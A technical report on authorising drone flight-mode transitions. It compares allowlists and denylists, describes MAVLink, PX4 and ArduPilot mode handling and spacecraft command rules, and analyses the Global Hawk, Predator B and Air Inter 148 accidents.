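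Steven Miller, Michael Whalen and Darren Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, report this type of analysis on the mode logic of Rockwell Collins's FCS 5000, a family of flight control systems for business and regional jets. The mode logic determines which vertical and lateral guidance modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over. The logic consisted of five linked diagrams with 36 modes, 172 events and 488 transitions.

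The work on an early specification found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker. The company's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more, but nobody ran ordinary testing alongside for comparison. Still, the specification was for an aircraft product, was written by professionals, and listed far more transitions than the drone's.

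Mode logic suits the method because it consists almost entirely of true-or-false values and named states. A guard such as "height above 3 metres" has to become a true-or-false value in the model, which then omits how quickly the height is changing. The checker also tests only the properties someone has written down, so if no one thinks to write the property about the road, it will not report a violation of that property.

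### How a correct list goes out of date

A list that passes every check describes the software as it was on the day of the checks. If a contractor later adds a ninth mode, ORBIT, for circling a chimney, an unchanged denylist will accept all 16 new transitions, whereas an unchanged allowlist will accept none. The denylist then has a gap even though nobody has edited it, and nothing in the file would prompt a reviewer to look at it again.

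Connected Places Catapult identifies three kinds of error that can come from changing the vocabulary used to define automated vehicles' design domains. In the first, a definition refers to a category that no longer exists, which validation software can catch. The same error would occur on the drone if a developer renamed MISSION to ROUTE, because several entries on the list would then match nothing.

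In the second, a definition wrongly includes something. A denylist does this whenever the vocabulary gains an item, as with ORBIT. An allowlist can do it too if the meaning of an item changes. In Catapult's example, a new version of the vocabulary extends "heavy rain" to higher rates of rainfall, so a vehicle whose definition allows heavy rain now has permission to operate in storms that nobody designed it for. For the drone, a firmware update might make RETURN fly straight home without first climbing to a safe height. The entries that permit RETURN would still match, but the evidence behind them would be for the old manoeuvre.

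In the third, a definition wrongly excludes something, which is the typical error of an allowlist. Refusing ORBIT looks harmless, but Catapult's warning is about also using the definition to choose tests. If developers test a vehicle only in scenarios that fit its design domain, a newly named condition drops out of the tests, even though the vehicle may meet it on the road. Catapult's search, described earlier, lets a scenario through while the vocabulary has no word for the feature. Once the feature has a name, an unchanged restrictive definition excludes it.

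Since either of the last two errors can be dangerous, Catapult concludes that the choice between the two forms of definition is unlikely to help prevent versioning errors. This follows if the same list controls the machine and selects its tests, but a gate's list only controls the machine. For a gate, wrongly accepting a mode is worse than wrongly refusing it, except when the mode is a new emergency mode. Wrongly accepting ORBIT could lead to the loss of the drone, rather than just a missed inspection. Catapult's warning still applies to the test plan. If the engineers derive their tests from the 14 permitted transitions, they will never test that the gate refuses ORBIT, or find out what happens if a program starts it by a route that bypasses the gate, so their tests should start from the inventory.

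Catapult also suggests tying each definition to a single version of the vocabulary, having every tool check that the versions match, and building a migration tool that shows the user any change in meaning. The drone can do something similar by storing, beside the allowlist, a fingerprint of the software that the evidence was for. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The drone compares fingerprints before it arms its motors, because refusing to fly is safe on the ground, and it stays there if they differ.

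### Mode lists in MAVLink and ArduPilot

Existing drone software makes such a check hard to rely on. MAVLink lets a vehicle add and remove modes at runtime, for example through a script on the autopilot or a program on a companion computer, and does not restrict this to when the vehicle is on the ground. The vehicle can signal a change in the set of modes by increasing a sequence number, which it then repeats about every ten seconds. A gate could monitor this number and reject any mode that appeared after the last review.

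The announcement is an optional part of the protocol, however, and the number counts changes to the set of modes, so it need not change when the program behind an existing mode is replaced. PX4's *Flight Modes* explains that a mode written as an outside ROS 2 program can override a built-in mode, even a safety-critical one. If the outside program crashes, PX4 goes back to the built-in mode, but this does not protect the drone against a replacement that keeps running and flies badly. PX4 still classes the interface as experimental. On such a system, an allowlist entry for RETURN permits whichever program currently runs under that name.

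The list can also permit the wrong mode if an identifier comes to refer to a different one. MAVLink numbers the modes in its replies, but the order may change after a restart or when the set of modes changes, so a list that permits "mode 6" could later permit a different mode. The separate identifiers for custom modes are more stable, although a vehicle may assign those for scripted modes dynamically. Names are the best of the three because they must be unique on a given autopilot, but a contractor can reuse a name for a new program.

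MAVLink's "not user selectable" mark is only advice to whoever designs the mode menu, so it does not work as a denylist either. Under the definition reproduced in pub.dev's *mavModePropertyNotUserSelectable top-level constant*, a page of a programming library, the flight controller may still select such a mode itself, for instance in a failsafe. One example is ArduPilot's Avoid_ADSB, which steers away from crewed aircraft and which ArduPilot advises owners not to make selectable by the pilot. A rule that "the pilot may not request this mode, but the collision-avoidance software may" belongs in the requester column of a transition table.

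Some ground stations show only modes that their developers hard-coded. In *Question about how Cockpit handles ArduSub flight modes*, sietse, a user of the underwater vehicle software ArduSub, asked whether the ground station Cockpit could detect newly added modes, and a developer confirmed that its lists were hard-coded. The vehicle accepts commands from any program that can reach it, and another ground station may list more modes, so a fixed menu only looks like an allowlist to the operator.

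ArduPilot has a setting, FLTMODE_GCSBLOCK, that lets the owner stop ground stations from selecting particular modes. It holds one on-off bit for each mode that can be blocked. The setting is a denylist that applies only to ground stations, so the pilot's radio control and the failsafes can still enter a blocked mode. An owner can imitate an allowlist by blocking every mode except the few in use, but a mode added in a later release will be open until the owner blocks it too. A mode without its own bit can't be blocked this way.

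### Tasks and the Machinery Regulation

A list of modes and transitions does not specify what the machine may do inside a mode. MISSION follows any route an operator uploads, so allowing the transition from HOLD to MISSION would permit a flight past the windows of a neighbouring school as well as one along the bridge. OFFBOARD permits any command from the other computer. For these modes, the engineers also need a list of tasks that specifies what the drone may do and where. The signed missions of the delivery robot described earlier are lists of this kind.

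The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will limit the tasks of some machines from 20 January 2027. Annex III sets safety requirements for manufacturers, and part of its point 1.2.1 covers machines that have some degree of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic can change by itself, wholly or in part. The control system of such a machine must not make it perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The consolidated text of May 2026 has this wording and keeps the same date.

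A later amendment does not change the wording of the task clause. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and that the Machinery Regulation still takes effect in January. Under Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

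The clause is default-deny in form, because it forbids any action outside the definition, whether or not anyone foresaw it. It probably does not apply to the inspection drone, because the Regulation excludes means of transport by air, and also aeronautical products where aviation law already covers the same requirements. It applies more clearly to a warehouse robot that keeps learning after its sale.

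The protection depends on how narrowly the task is defined. If the task is "moving goods", a warehouse robot could carry a drum of solvent past the canteen and the manufacturer could still claim that it had stayed within its task. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, asks who should define the task. The user, rather than the manufacturer, typically decides which jobs a robot does and where, and often changes these decisions. A software update or a new arm may also call for a wider definition. Mahler expects future technical standards to settle these points.

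In one possible arrangement, the manufacturer lists the kinds of task for which it has evidence, *M*, and the user lists the jobs that the robot should do on this site, *S*. The robot performs a task only if it is on both lists (*M* ∩ *S*). Users can then change *S* every day without taking the robot beyond what the manufacturer has assessed. The arrangement is less convenient when a user fits a new arm. *M* contains nothing about the arm, so the robot will not use it until someone has assessed it, and a user who has paid for the arm will be tempted to switch the check off.

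A machine that learns could start doing tasks that are not on its certified list. The Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when the product goes on sale. The control system must also prevent changes to settings or rules, including those the machine generates while learning, if they could lead to hazardous situations. A robot may therefore learn a quicker way to stack boxes, but it must not add tasks to its list if that would be dangerous. The Regulation also helps with version checks, because it requires the machine to be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to that software.

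Engineers usually define the "movement space" as an area on a map, and the contents of that area can change without the boundary changing. No version check on the machine will detect this. Connected Places Catapult notes the same problem for vehicles that may drive only inside a mapped boundary, because the roads within it change over time. It recommends that the definition state which changes are acceptable and that the vehicle treat any others as having left its design domain. For the drone, new scaffolding around a bridge pier would be such a change, and the operator's map would still show the same permitted area.

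## Checking a mode command before it takes effect

An allowlist protects the drone only if a program, the authorisation gate, checks every command against it before the command reaches the motors. The gate can be short because the engineers did most of the work when they wrote the table of transitions, but it has to run its checks in order and refuse the command if any information is missing.

### One request in seven steps

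The drone is in HOLD, 25 metres above a riverbank beside a bridge. A supervisor sends OFFBOARD so that another computer can steer it along a crack in the concrete. The table permits a supervisor to do this if the drone has a valid position, is more than 10 metres up and clear of the road, and the other computer's signal has been steady for 5 seconds. After a flight that ended with an almost empty battery, the engineers added a fifth condition, a charge of at least 40 per cent. The battery monitor normally reports once a second, but its last report, of 62 per cent, is 9 seconds old.

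| Step | What the gate does | Result for this request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard form | Rewrites the message as a fixed set of fields and rejects it if it contains an unknown field | A request for OFFBOARD, sent 0.3 seconds ago |
| 2. Requester | Checks the signature and finds the sender's role | Valid signature, supervisor |
| 3. Table | Looks up the current mode, the requested mode and the requester | HOLD to OFFBOARD by a supervisor is on the list |
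| 4. Guard | Tests each condition on fresh readings | Four conditions hold; the fifth fails because the reading is too old |
| 5. Commit | Changes the mode in one step | Not reached |
| 6. Confirm | Checks that the drone has entered the mode | Not reached |
| 7. Log | Records the decision and the reason | "Refused: battery reading 9 s old, limit 3 s" |

The first step is necessary because the same request can take several forms. MAVLink has both standard and custom identifiers for modes, so a gate that compared raw messages with its table might recognise one form of OFFBOARD and miss the other. Unknown fields are a problem when the gate and the autopilot run different software versions. If the gate ignores a field such as "skip checks" but a newer autopilot acts on it, the autopilot carries out a command that the gate did not approve. The gate keeps a copy of the original message for the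 second step because that is the version the sender signed. A signature shows only that the sender holds the key, so supervisors and trainees need different keys if the table treats them differently.

In the fourth step, a condition counts as true only if a reading exists, is recent enough and passes the test. A reading taken at time *t* is recent enough at time *T* if *T* − *t* ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is the greatest age the engineers accept for that sensor. They base *τ* partly on how quickly the measured quantity can change. A drone that can descend at 3 metres a second may be 1.5 metres lower than it was half a second ago, so requiring a half-second-old reading of at least 10 metres guarantees a height of only 8.5 metres.

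Charge changes far more slowly, and a battery that held 62 per cent nine seconds ago almost certainly holds more than 40 per cent now. The gate still refuses the command, because a monitor that has missed eight reports may have failed, and so may the battery. Refusing does little harm here, since the drone can keep hovering while the supervisor investigates. Refusing to land could do more harm, so the guard on LAND has no battery condition.

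When a condition contains "not", counting missing data as false can make the gate accept a command it should reject. A programmer might check that a drone is clear of the road by computing "not above the road". If the position is missing, "above the road" counts as false, so "not above the road" counts as true and the gate accepts. The rule has to apply to the whole condition, "known to be clear of the road". Cedar's skipped prohibition on landing in water fails in much the same way.

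If every condition holds, the gate commits the change. Each mode has its own control law, sensors and limits, and the gate has to switch them together between two cycles of the control loop. Otherwise the drone could briefly follow the other computer's commands under limits meant for hovering. The gate then checks that the drone is in OFFBOARD. MAVLink reports the intended mode alongside the current one, so a ground station can also detect a failed change.

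The log needs to include the reason for each refusal because different refusals call for different responses. A supervisor who reads "battery reading 9 s old" knows to check the battery monitor, whereas one who reads only "refused" may just press the button again. For privileged spacecraft commands, the Aerospace Corporation suggests logging parameter values and the steps taken to verify them.

### Global Hawk, 1999: a command from the wrong range

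Some aircraft have accepted a harmful command because they could not identify its sender. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999) reports that the second Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude reconnaissance drone, crashed on the test range at Edwards Air Force Base, California, on 29 March 1999. The aircraft carried a flight termination system, which lets safety staff on the ground bring down an aircraft that is out of control.

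According to AP (1999), the Air Force's accident board found that the aircraft, at 41,000 feet, had lost the signal from Edwards and begun to receive the next strongest one, a termination signal from the range at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that a second team was trying out the command there before another Global Hawk test, and that the aircraft could not tell the two stations apart. The aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive.

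Neither default would have saved the aircraft if the gate had checked only the requested mode, because termination was a permitted change in flight. A check on the order of commands would probably have accepted the termination command too, since NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft received both the arm and destruct commands from the uninvolved range.

The outcome does depend on the default if the gate also checks who is making the request. An allowlist for this flight would have named the ranges in charge of it and left out Nellis. A denylist would have blocked Nellis only if the planners had named it in advance, and they had little reason to think of it. According to FlightGlobal (2000), the Air Force required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and Nellis was in another. The journalist Norris puts the transmitter more than 250 kilometres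 away, within the roughly 400-kilometre radio line of sight from 41,000 feet.

An allowlist of requesters would have worked only if the signals had identified their senders, so this accident is evidence mainly for authentication and secondarily for default-deny. But if an aircraft is heading for a town and the safety officer's key has expired, a strict authentication check will refuse the one command that could stop it. The Air Force changed its flight procedures after the accident, and AP reports that it stopped using the signal system.

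### Predator B, 2006: a guard on paper

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large surveillance drone, crashed while US Customs and Border Protection was flying it along the Mexican border, although the right person had sent a permitted command. According to FlightGlobal, the ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first and another operator worked the sensors from the second, but both consoles had a control that could stop the engine.

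accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, which reproduces the account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, explains how that control mattered. On the second console, operators typically left the lever in its middle position. The checklist for a locked console told the pilot to move it forward before he transferred control, so that the engine would keep running. The first console locked up, and the pilot switched to the second without using the checklist. Its lever was at fuel cut-off, and the engine stopped. The aircraft hit the ground at about 3.50 a.m. in a remote area north-west of Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody on the ground, as AeroSafety World (2007) reports.

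NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. An NTSB letter adds contributing factors, including repeated, unresolved console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures.

In this report's terms, the transfer of control was a transition and "the levers match" was its guard. A default-deny rule for transitions would have accepted the transfer, because it was the remedy for a locked console and so would have been on any allowlist. The engineers would have needed software that enforced the guard.

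Refusing the transfer would have left the pilot with a console that did not work. The software could instead have accepted the transfer and kept the fuel valve open until someone moved the new console's lever to match. Only moving the lever back after that would have counted as a request to stop the engine. Control engineers call a handover without a sudden change in output "bumpless transfer".

### What PX4 checks

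PX4 enforces its guards in software. The published list of them is generated from the source code, which avoids the mismatches in ArduPilot's table of modes. On a multi-rotor drone, PX4 lists three conditions for Offboard mode: a measured rate of rotation, a known attitude and a signal from the other computer. PX4 enables the mode only after receiving that signal for more than a second, and it takes back control if the signal stops.

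None of PX4's mode requirements concerns the battery, which PX4 handles with a failsafe. The supervisor's request would therefore pass the mode check even with a stale battery reading. An operator who wants a battery condition for entering a mode has to add it elsewhere.

The conditions also differ in how recent the data must be. A manual controller meets its requirement only while its signal has not timed out, but PX4 accepts a valid mission left in storage from an earlier session. An operator who forgets to upload today's route can therefore start yesterday's. A stricter check would compare the stored route with the one approved for this flight.

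PX4 has looser guards on some modes that a drone may need in trouble. On a multi-rotor drone, Hold needs a reliable global position, while Land accepts a local position of poor accuracy. Some guards also depend on the source of the request. An owner can set limits on wind and flight time that stop a pilot from selecting Hold or Mission, but these limits don't apply to modes that a failsafe commands. Users cannot select PX4's termination state, which the autopilot enters only when a failsafe escalates.

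PX4's interface for external ROS 2 programs determines which requirements apply to a mode, so developers who write a mode as an external program are less likely to forget a requirement than those who add a mode to the autopilot's source code.

### What spacecraft practice requires

Spacecraft operators cannot physically reach the vehicle after a mistake, and their rules for commands are more explicit. NASA's *SWE-134* lists 12 things that a project's safety-critical or mission-critical software must do. The list is part of NPR 7150.2, the agency's software engineering requirements. Revision D, which expires on 8 March 2027 (NASA, 2022), kept the 12 items from revision C unchanged.

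Several of these requirements correspond to steps in the drone's gate. The software must perform prerequisite checks before it executes a safety-critical command, check the integrity of its inputs and outputs, and move safely between all predefined known states. It must start and restart in a known safe state and be able to put the system into a safe state. It must also reject a command that arrives out of order if executing it then could be hazardous.

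That last condition applies only once somebody has recognised the hazard. If nobody has thought about UPDATE arriving during a flight, a project could allow the command and still believe that it had met the requirement. In the accompanying guidance, NASA goes further and recommends that transitions between modes follow predefined workflows, and that the software block a command until it has explicitly met every prerequisite, including sensor validation and operator confirmation. One of NASA's examples is a check that a device is disarmed before it enters maintenance mode, which would keep the drone out of UPDATE and CALIBRATE in flight.

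A gate can also fail by refusing a command that the crew needs. An earlier edition of NASA's *SWE-134* addresses both errors, requiring that a safety-critical command work when needed and that the software prevent it when the system is in the wrong mode or state. For the drone, testing that LAND works on a low battery is as necessary as testing that UPDATE is refused at 40 metres.

SPARTA is the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. Its requirements under *Malicious Use of hardware commands* allow a spacecraft to accept hazardous commands only when prerequisite checks are satisfied. This is default-deny for any command that the mission has classed as hazardous. It does not cover unclassified commands, so the classification also needs a default. The safer default is to treat a command as hazardous until somebody has shown otherwise.

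SPARTA addresses part of this gap by requiring the owner to know every command the vehicle will accept. Manufacturers who reuse a design may leave old commands in it, including test functions that the new owner never requested or tested. SPARTA recommends deleting test commands that the flight does not need. By the common account of how Phobos 1 was lost, this would have saved the spacecraft.

SPARTA also requires validating a functionally independent parameter before any sequence that could remove an inhibit, a barrier that prevents a dangerous action. Before entering UPDATE, for example, the drone could check the current drawn by its motors as well as the autopilot's "landed" flag. If the flag is wrong, the motor current can still show that the drone is flying. This check does not catch cases where the sensors agree but are all wrong.

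### Other routes to the same effect

All of these checks depend on the command passing through the gate. Under the principle of complete mediation, a system must check that every request is authorised, whatever route it takes. The principle comes from the same 1975 list of design principles as fail-safe defaults, and it covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also calls for caution about reusing stored decisions. If the drone's gate stores the decision that an employee may use OFFBOARD, it will keep accepting his requests after the company withdraws permission.

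Of the ways to bypass the gate, a settings change is the easiest to overlook. The drone's 40 per cent battery limit is stored in memory, and a program that can set it to zero can then enter OFFBOARD on a nearly empty battery, even though the gate works as designed. PX4's limits on wind and flight time are also settings, and both are off by default, so restoring the default values removes those guards. The gate should therefore treat a write to the allowlist file, or to any setting that a guard uses, as a separate command with its own requester and conditions.

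Two parts of the software may also act on the same message. A bug report on GitHub describes how PX4 handles a command to fly to a new position. If the message lacks a flag for changing mode, the Commander module replies that the command is unsupported. The Navigator module receives the same message and, if the drone is armed, sets the new target position anyway. This is one user's account, and whether the drone then moves may depend on its mode. But it illustrates why a gate should check each message before any module receives it, and pass on only the messages it approves. If the modules receive the message at the same time as the gate, a refusal changes the reply but does not stop them from acting on the message.

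SPARTA describes maintenance commands that act directly on a device and bypass much of the checking in the flight software, such as calibration modes, built-in tests and writes to a device's registers. On some spacecraft these work only in maintenance modes, and on others an intermediate processor makes them reachable at any time. On the drone, a second computer wired to the speed controllers could bypass the checks in a similar way. It could send all the controllers the same signal while the drone still reported HOLD, and sending them all the same signal is what makes CALIBRATE deadly in flight. The engineers can prevent this by letting only one program write to the motors and having that program check the current mode.

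The table also omits start-up, because all 56 transitions begin in a mode and a drone that has just been switched on isn't in one yet. The technician relies on this gap to start the drone directly in UPDATE at the workbench. If the flight controller restarts in mid-air and reads the technician's old choice from memory, the drone will start in UPDATE while flying. NASA's rule about restarting in a known safe state applies, but the safe state depends on where the drone is, because the motors should be off on the bench and on in the air. The start-up code has to establish whether the drone is on the ground before it chooses a mode, and it should enter a maintenance mode only on positive evidence that it is.

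The Predator B's engine stopped in this way. The pilot asked to change consoles, but because of a lever's position, the change shut down the engine. No gate had checked the request as a shutdown command.

### Between the check and the change

Even a gate that checks every command can approve one transition and carry out another if the drone's state changes in between. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Suppose the battery monitor is working again and the gate approves a switch from HOLD to OFFBOARD. A tenth of a second later, before the gate commits the change, a low-battery failsafe moves the drone to RETURN. The gate then puts the drone in OFFBOARD, which cancels the flight home. The drone has switched from RETURN to OFFBOARD, one of the 16 transitions between flying modes that nobody has examined.

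To prevent this, the gate can repeat the lookup and the guard check in the same control cycle as the change, and commit the change only if the current mode is still the one it checked. All mode changes, including those from failsafes, should pass through a single queue so that no two can overlap. The queue also needs priorities, because a failsafe should not wait behind an operator's request.

Delay on the radio link produces a slower version of the same error. A comment in the source code of *MavCommandQueue*, part of the widely used ground station QGroundControl, explains why the software generally does not resend commands that receive no answer. Its example is a command to arm the motors that fails twice on a noisy link and succeeds on the third attempt, six seconds later. By then the user may have walked up to the vehicle to find out what was wrong. The drone's gate can add protection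 by rejecting any request more than, say, two seconds old, which requires the drone and the ground station to agree on the time.

Spacecraft operators can often contact the vehicle only while it passes over a ground station. The Aerospace Corporation suggests holding points that fit these passes, so that operators can confirm the effect of one command before they send the next. It adds that operators should still be able to take essential recovery actions when the vehicle is in a constrained state.

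### When the gate stops working

The gate is a program and can crash. If the autopilot then refuses every mode change, the drone cannot land on command. If it accepts every mode change, the drone becomes default-allow just when its software is known to be faulty. Engineers can choose the second behaviour without noticing it, for example by writing "if the gate does not answer within half a second, proceed". Anyone who can flood the gate with requests can then bypass it. SPARTA recommends that a spacecraft reserve processor time, memory and link capacity for essential functions, including the authentication of commands.

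People also bypass gates on purpose. A technician who has to turn off the check for an afternoon's work may forget to turn it on again. SPARTA recommends enabling maintenance functions only for a limited time and in certain modes, disabling them again after a timeout or reset, and showing their current state in the vehicle's telemetry. The drone could allow CALIBRATE only on the ground and for ten minutes after a technician requests it, and show a warning on the ground station until the time runs out.

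A failure in one part of the gate does not have to stop the whole gate. One SPARTA requirement covers a spacecraft that cannot guarantee a minimal record of its actions. The spacecraft must block hazardous procedures but still allow the essential actions that make it safe. It must also tell operators that the missing record caused the refusal, so that they do not look for a fault in the command.

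The drone's engineers can apply the same division to a complete crash of the main gate by storing a small backup table in the autopilot itself. Of the 14 certified transitions, 11 lead to HOLD, RETURN or LAND. One of these, LAND to HOLD, is dangerous near the ground without its height guard, so a backup that cannot evaluate guards should leave it out. The other ten let the drone stop, fly home or land while the main gate restarts. The engineers may also want to include the HOLD to MANUAL transition, because a pilot with a working radio control may be the last resort when the software is failing.

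## Why a mode cannot be bounded like a speed

The drone's gate needs a separate entry for each of its 14 certified transitions, whereas a speed limit is a single number. A maximum of 8 metres a second rules out 8.01, 9 and 90 metres a second, even though no engineer considered those particular values. Modes cannot be limited in the same way, because the methods for limiting numbers depend on an order or a distance, and modes have neither.

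### Clamps and safety filters

The simplest method is clamping, which moves a value outside a range to the nearest end of that range. For a requested value *u*:

output = min(max(*u*, lower), upper)

With limits of 0 and 8, a request for 5 stays at 5, a request for 12 becomes 8 and a request for −2 becomes 0. The formula only compares values, so it works for anything that has an order, such as speeds, heights and temperatures.

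Clamping a mistaken speed command still carries out part of it. If an operator means 0.8 metres a second but types 80, a drone clamped to 8 flies ten times faster than he wanted. Refusing the value would have shown him the mistake.

Fixed limits also don't account for the machine's situation. Descending at 3 metres a second is harmless at a height of 40 metres but dangerous at 6. Control engineers can handle this with a control barrier function, a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. They choose *h* so that some available input can always keep it zero or positive. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, where a car has to stay safe within the limits of its actuators.

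A program known as a safety filter then replaces each request with the nearest input that keeps the state safe. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the problem that the filter solves:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all *u* in *U*

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

| Symbol | Meaning | For a drone that must stay above 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The machine's state | Its height *z*, in metres |
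| *u*₀ | The requested input | A vertical speed, such as −3 metres a second (downwards) |
| *u* | The input that the filter sends instead | The vertical speed that the drone flies |
| *U* | The inputs that the actuators can deliver | −3 to 3 metres a second |
| ‖*u* − *u*₀‖ | The distance between the two inputs | The difference between the two speeds |
| *f*(*x*) | How the state changes without any input | 0, because the drone hovers |
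| *B*(*x*) | How strongly the input changes the state | 1 |
| *h*(*x*) | The safety function | *z* − 5 |
| ∇*h*(*x*) | How *h* changes as the state changes | 1 |
| *α* | A positive number that sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit | 0.5 per second |

For the drone, the condition reduces to *u* ≥ −0.5(*z* − 5). The filter passes a request to descend at 3 metres a second unchanged at heights of 11 metres or more. At 7 metres it limits descent to 1 metre a second, and at 5 metres it allows no descent at all. If the drone starts inside the safe set, it stays there.

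The drone in this example can change its vertical speed instantly, which no real drone can do. A real drone's motors control thrust, which changes the speed first and the height only afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the filter cannot enforce a condition that the input does not affect directly, and refers to higher-order barrier functions for such cases. The problem may also have no solution. Suppose the drone is 1 metre above its floor, falling at 3 metres a second, and can slow by at most 2 metres a second every second. It needs 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop, so no input will keep it above the floor.

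*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when safety and actuator limits conflict in linear systems, where the rates of change are weighted sums of the state and the input. It shows how to find regions where the safety filter always has a solution, and that with a suitable measure of distance the whole problem becomes a form of clamping.

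A system can also satisfy its safety condition without completing its task, as a drone does if it hovers behind a chimney forever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with a controller that would bring the machine to its target from any starting point. It then examines how adding a safety filter can leave the machine stuck at the wrong point, circling, or drifting away without limit.

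### The nearest certified mode

Computers store modes as numbers, so a programmer could clamp them, but the result would depend on how the modes were numbered. Numbered in the order they first appeared, the drone's modes are HOLD 1, MANUAL 2, MISSION 3, RETURN 4, LAND 5, OFFBOARD 6, CALIBRATE 7 and UPDATE 8. The flying modes run from 1 to 6, so the clamp would turn a request for UPDATE into OFFBOARD, which gives control of the drone to another computer. If the modes were numbered alphabetically, the flying modes would run from 2 to 7, and the same request would become RETURN.

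The midpoint between LAND and CALIBRATE is equally arbitrary, since it is OFFBOARD in the first numbering and HOLD in the alphabetical one. The numbers are only labels, and no drone behaviour is halfway between descending under control and sending every motor the same signal.

The safety filter fails for a similar reason. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who runs the company STATE16, describes such a filter as choosing the closest authorised action "under the chosen norm", where a norm is a rule for measuring distance. He adds that the filter works only if the action, the state and the constraints are in a form it can evaluate.

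Any set of labels can be given a distance that is 0 between a label and itself and 1 between any two different labels. This distance makes all six flying modes equally near to UPDATE, so it gives the filter no reason to prefer one of them. Engineers could instead count the certified transitions between two modes, but no certified transition leads to UPDATE. They could also write a table by hand that lists a replacement for each refused mode. That might be useful, but people would have to fill in and review the table, as they do the allowlist, and the replacements would not be based on a distance between modes.

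A pilot who asks for 12 metres a second and gets 8 still flies in the direction he chose, only more slowly, but if he asks for MANUAL and gets LAND, the aircraft does something different in kind from what he requested.

The order of numbers also helps with testing. If the drone flies steadily at 4, 6 and 8 metres a second, engineers can reasonably expect it to do so at 7, because the forces on it change gradually with speed. Where there are exceptions, such as a rotor speed that makes the frame resonate, engineers exclude a band within the range. Even with these exceptions, a finite number of flights can support a claim about infinitely many speeds. But successful flights in HOLD and LAND, however many, are not evidence of how the drone will behave in CALIBRATE.

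### When a limit is missing

A specification may also set no limit on a number, and software often treats this omission as permission. JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing what a data file may contain, is a documented example. If a schema describes a speed as a number but omits "maximum", the speed can be arbitrarily large. Omitting the list of required fields has the same effect as writing an empty list, so the speed may also be absent. PX4 likewise applies no limit on wind or flight time when these optional limits are not set.

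If the drone's engineers set a maximum speed for MISSION but forget to set one for OFFBOARD, the software may allow any speed in that mode. This is default-allow, and it is easy to overlook because the rest of the file looks restrictive.

Setting missing limits to zero does not solve the problem. A maximum speed of zero keeps the drone still, which is usually safe, but a minimum height of zero lets it fly into the ground. A program that fills in missing limits automatically may not distinguish maximums from minimums.

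A limit can also be present and have no effect. Computers use a value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to anything. A check that refuses a request only if the speed is greater than the limit therefore accepts the request if either value is NaN, because the comparison is false.

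Clamping may not catch NaN. In typical implementations of the C++ standard library, min(max(*u*, lower), upper) returns NaN when *u* is NaN. If the programmer writes max(lower, *u*) instead, the result is the lower limit. The two versions agree for every ordinary number. The data format may not keep NaN out either, because although the JSON standard does not allow it, the JSON parser in Python's standard library accepts it by default.

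The remedy is to make every limit a required field and to reject any limit that is neither a finite number nor the word "unlimited" when the drone loads its specification, before it arms. An author who wants no limit then has to write "unlimited", which a reviewer can see and question. In flight, the check should accept *u* only if lower ≤ *u* ≤ upper, and otherwise refuse it. NaN fails this test because both comparisons are false. A missing value needs its own test, because some languages silently convert it to zero.

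### Air Inter 148: one number in two modes

Even a complete set of limits assumes that everyone agrees on what the number measures, and changing the mode can change what it measures. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain with its autopilot on, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew began the descent at the right distance from the airport, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

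The A320's autopilot had two modes for setting a steady descent. In vertical speed mode the pilot set a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode he set the slope of the path in degrees. He used the same knob and window for both, and switched between them with a button some distance from the knob. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The letters naming the active mode were about a third the size of the digits. In his briefing, the captain had correctly converted the 5.5 per cent slope on the chart into 3.3 degrees.

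To compare the two readings, take a ground speed of 155 knots, or about 15,700 feet per minute. The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the path angle, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577.

| Window | Active mode | Rate of descent at 155 knots | Path angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3.3 | Flight path angle | About 905 feet per minute | 3.3 degrees |
| -33 | Vertical speed | 3,300 feet per minute | About 11.9 degrees |

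At 170 knots, a ground speed the Commission used in its analysis, the angle reading gives a descent of about 990 feet per minute. The vertical speed reading gives a path of 10.9 degrees, and the aircraft would descend more than three times as fast as intended.

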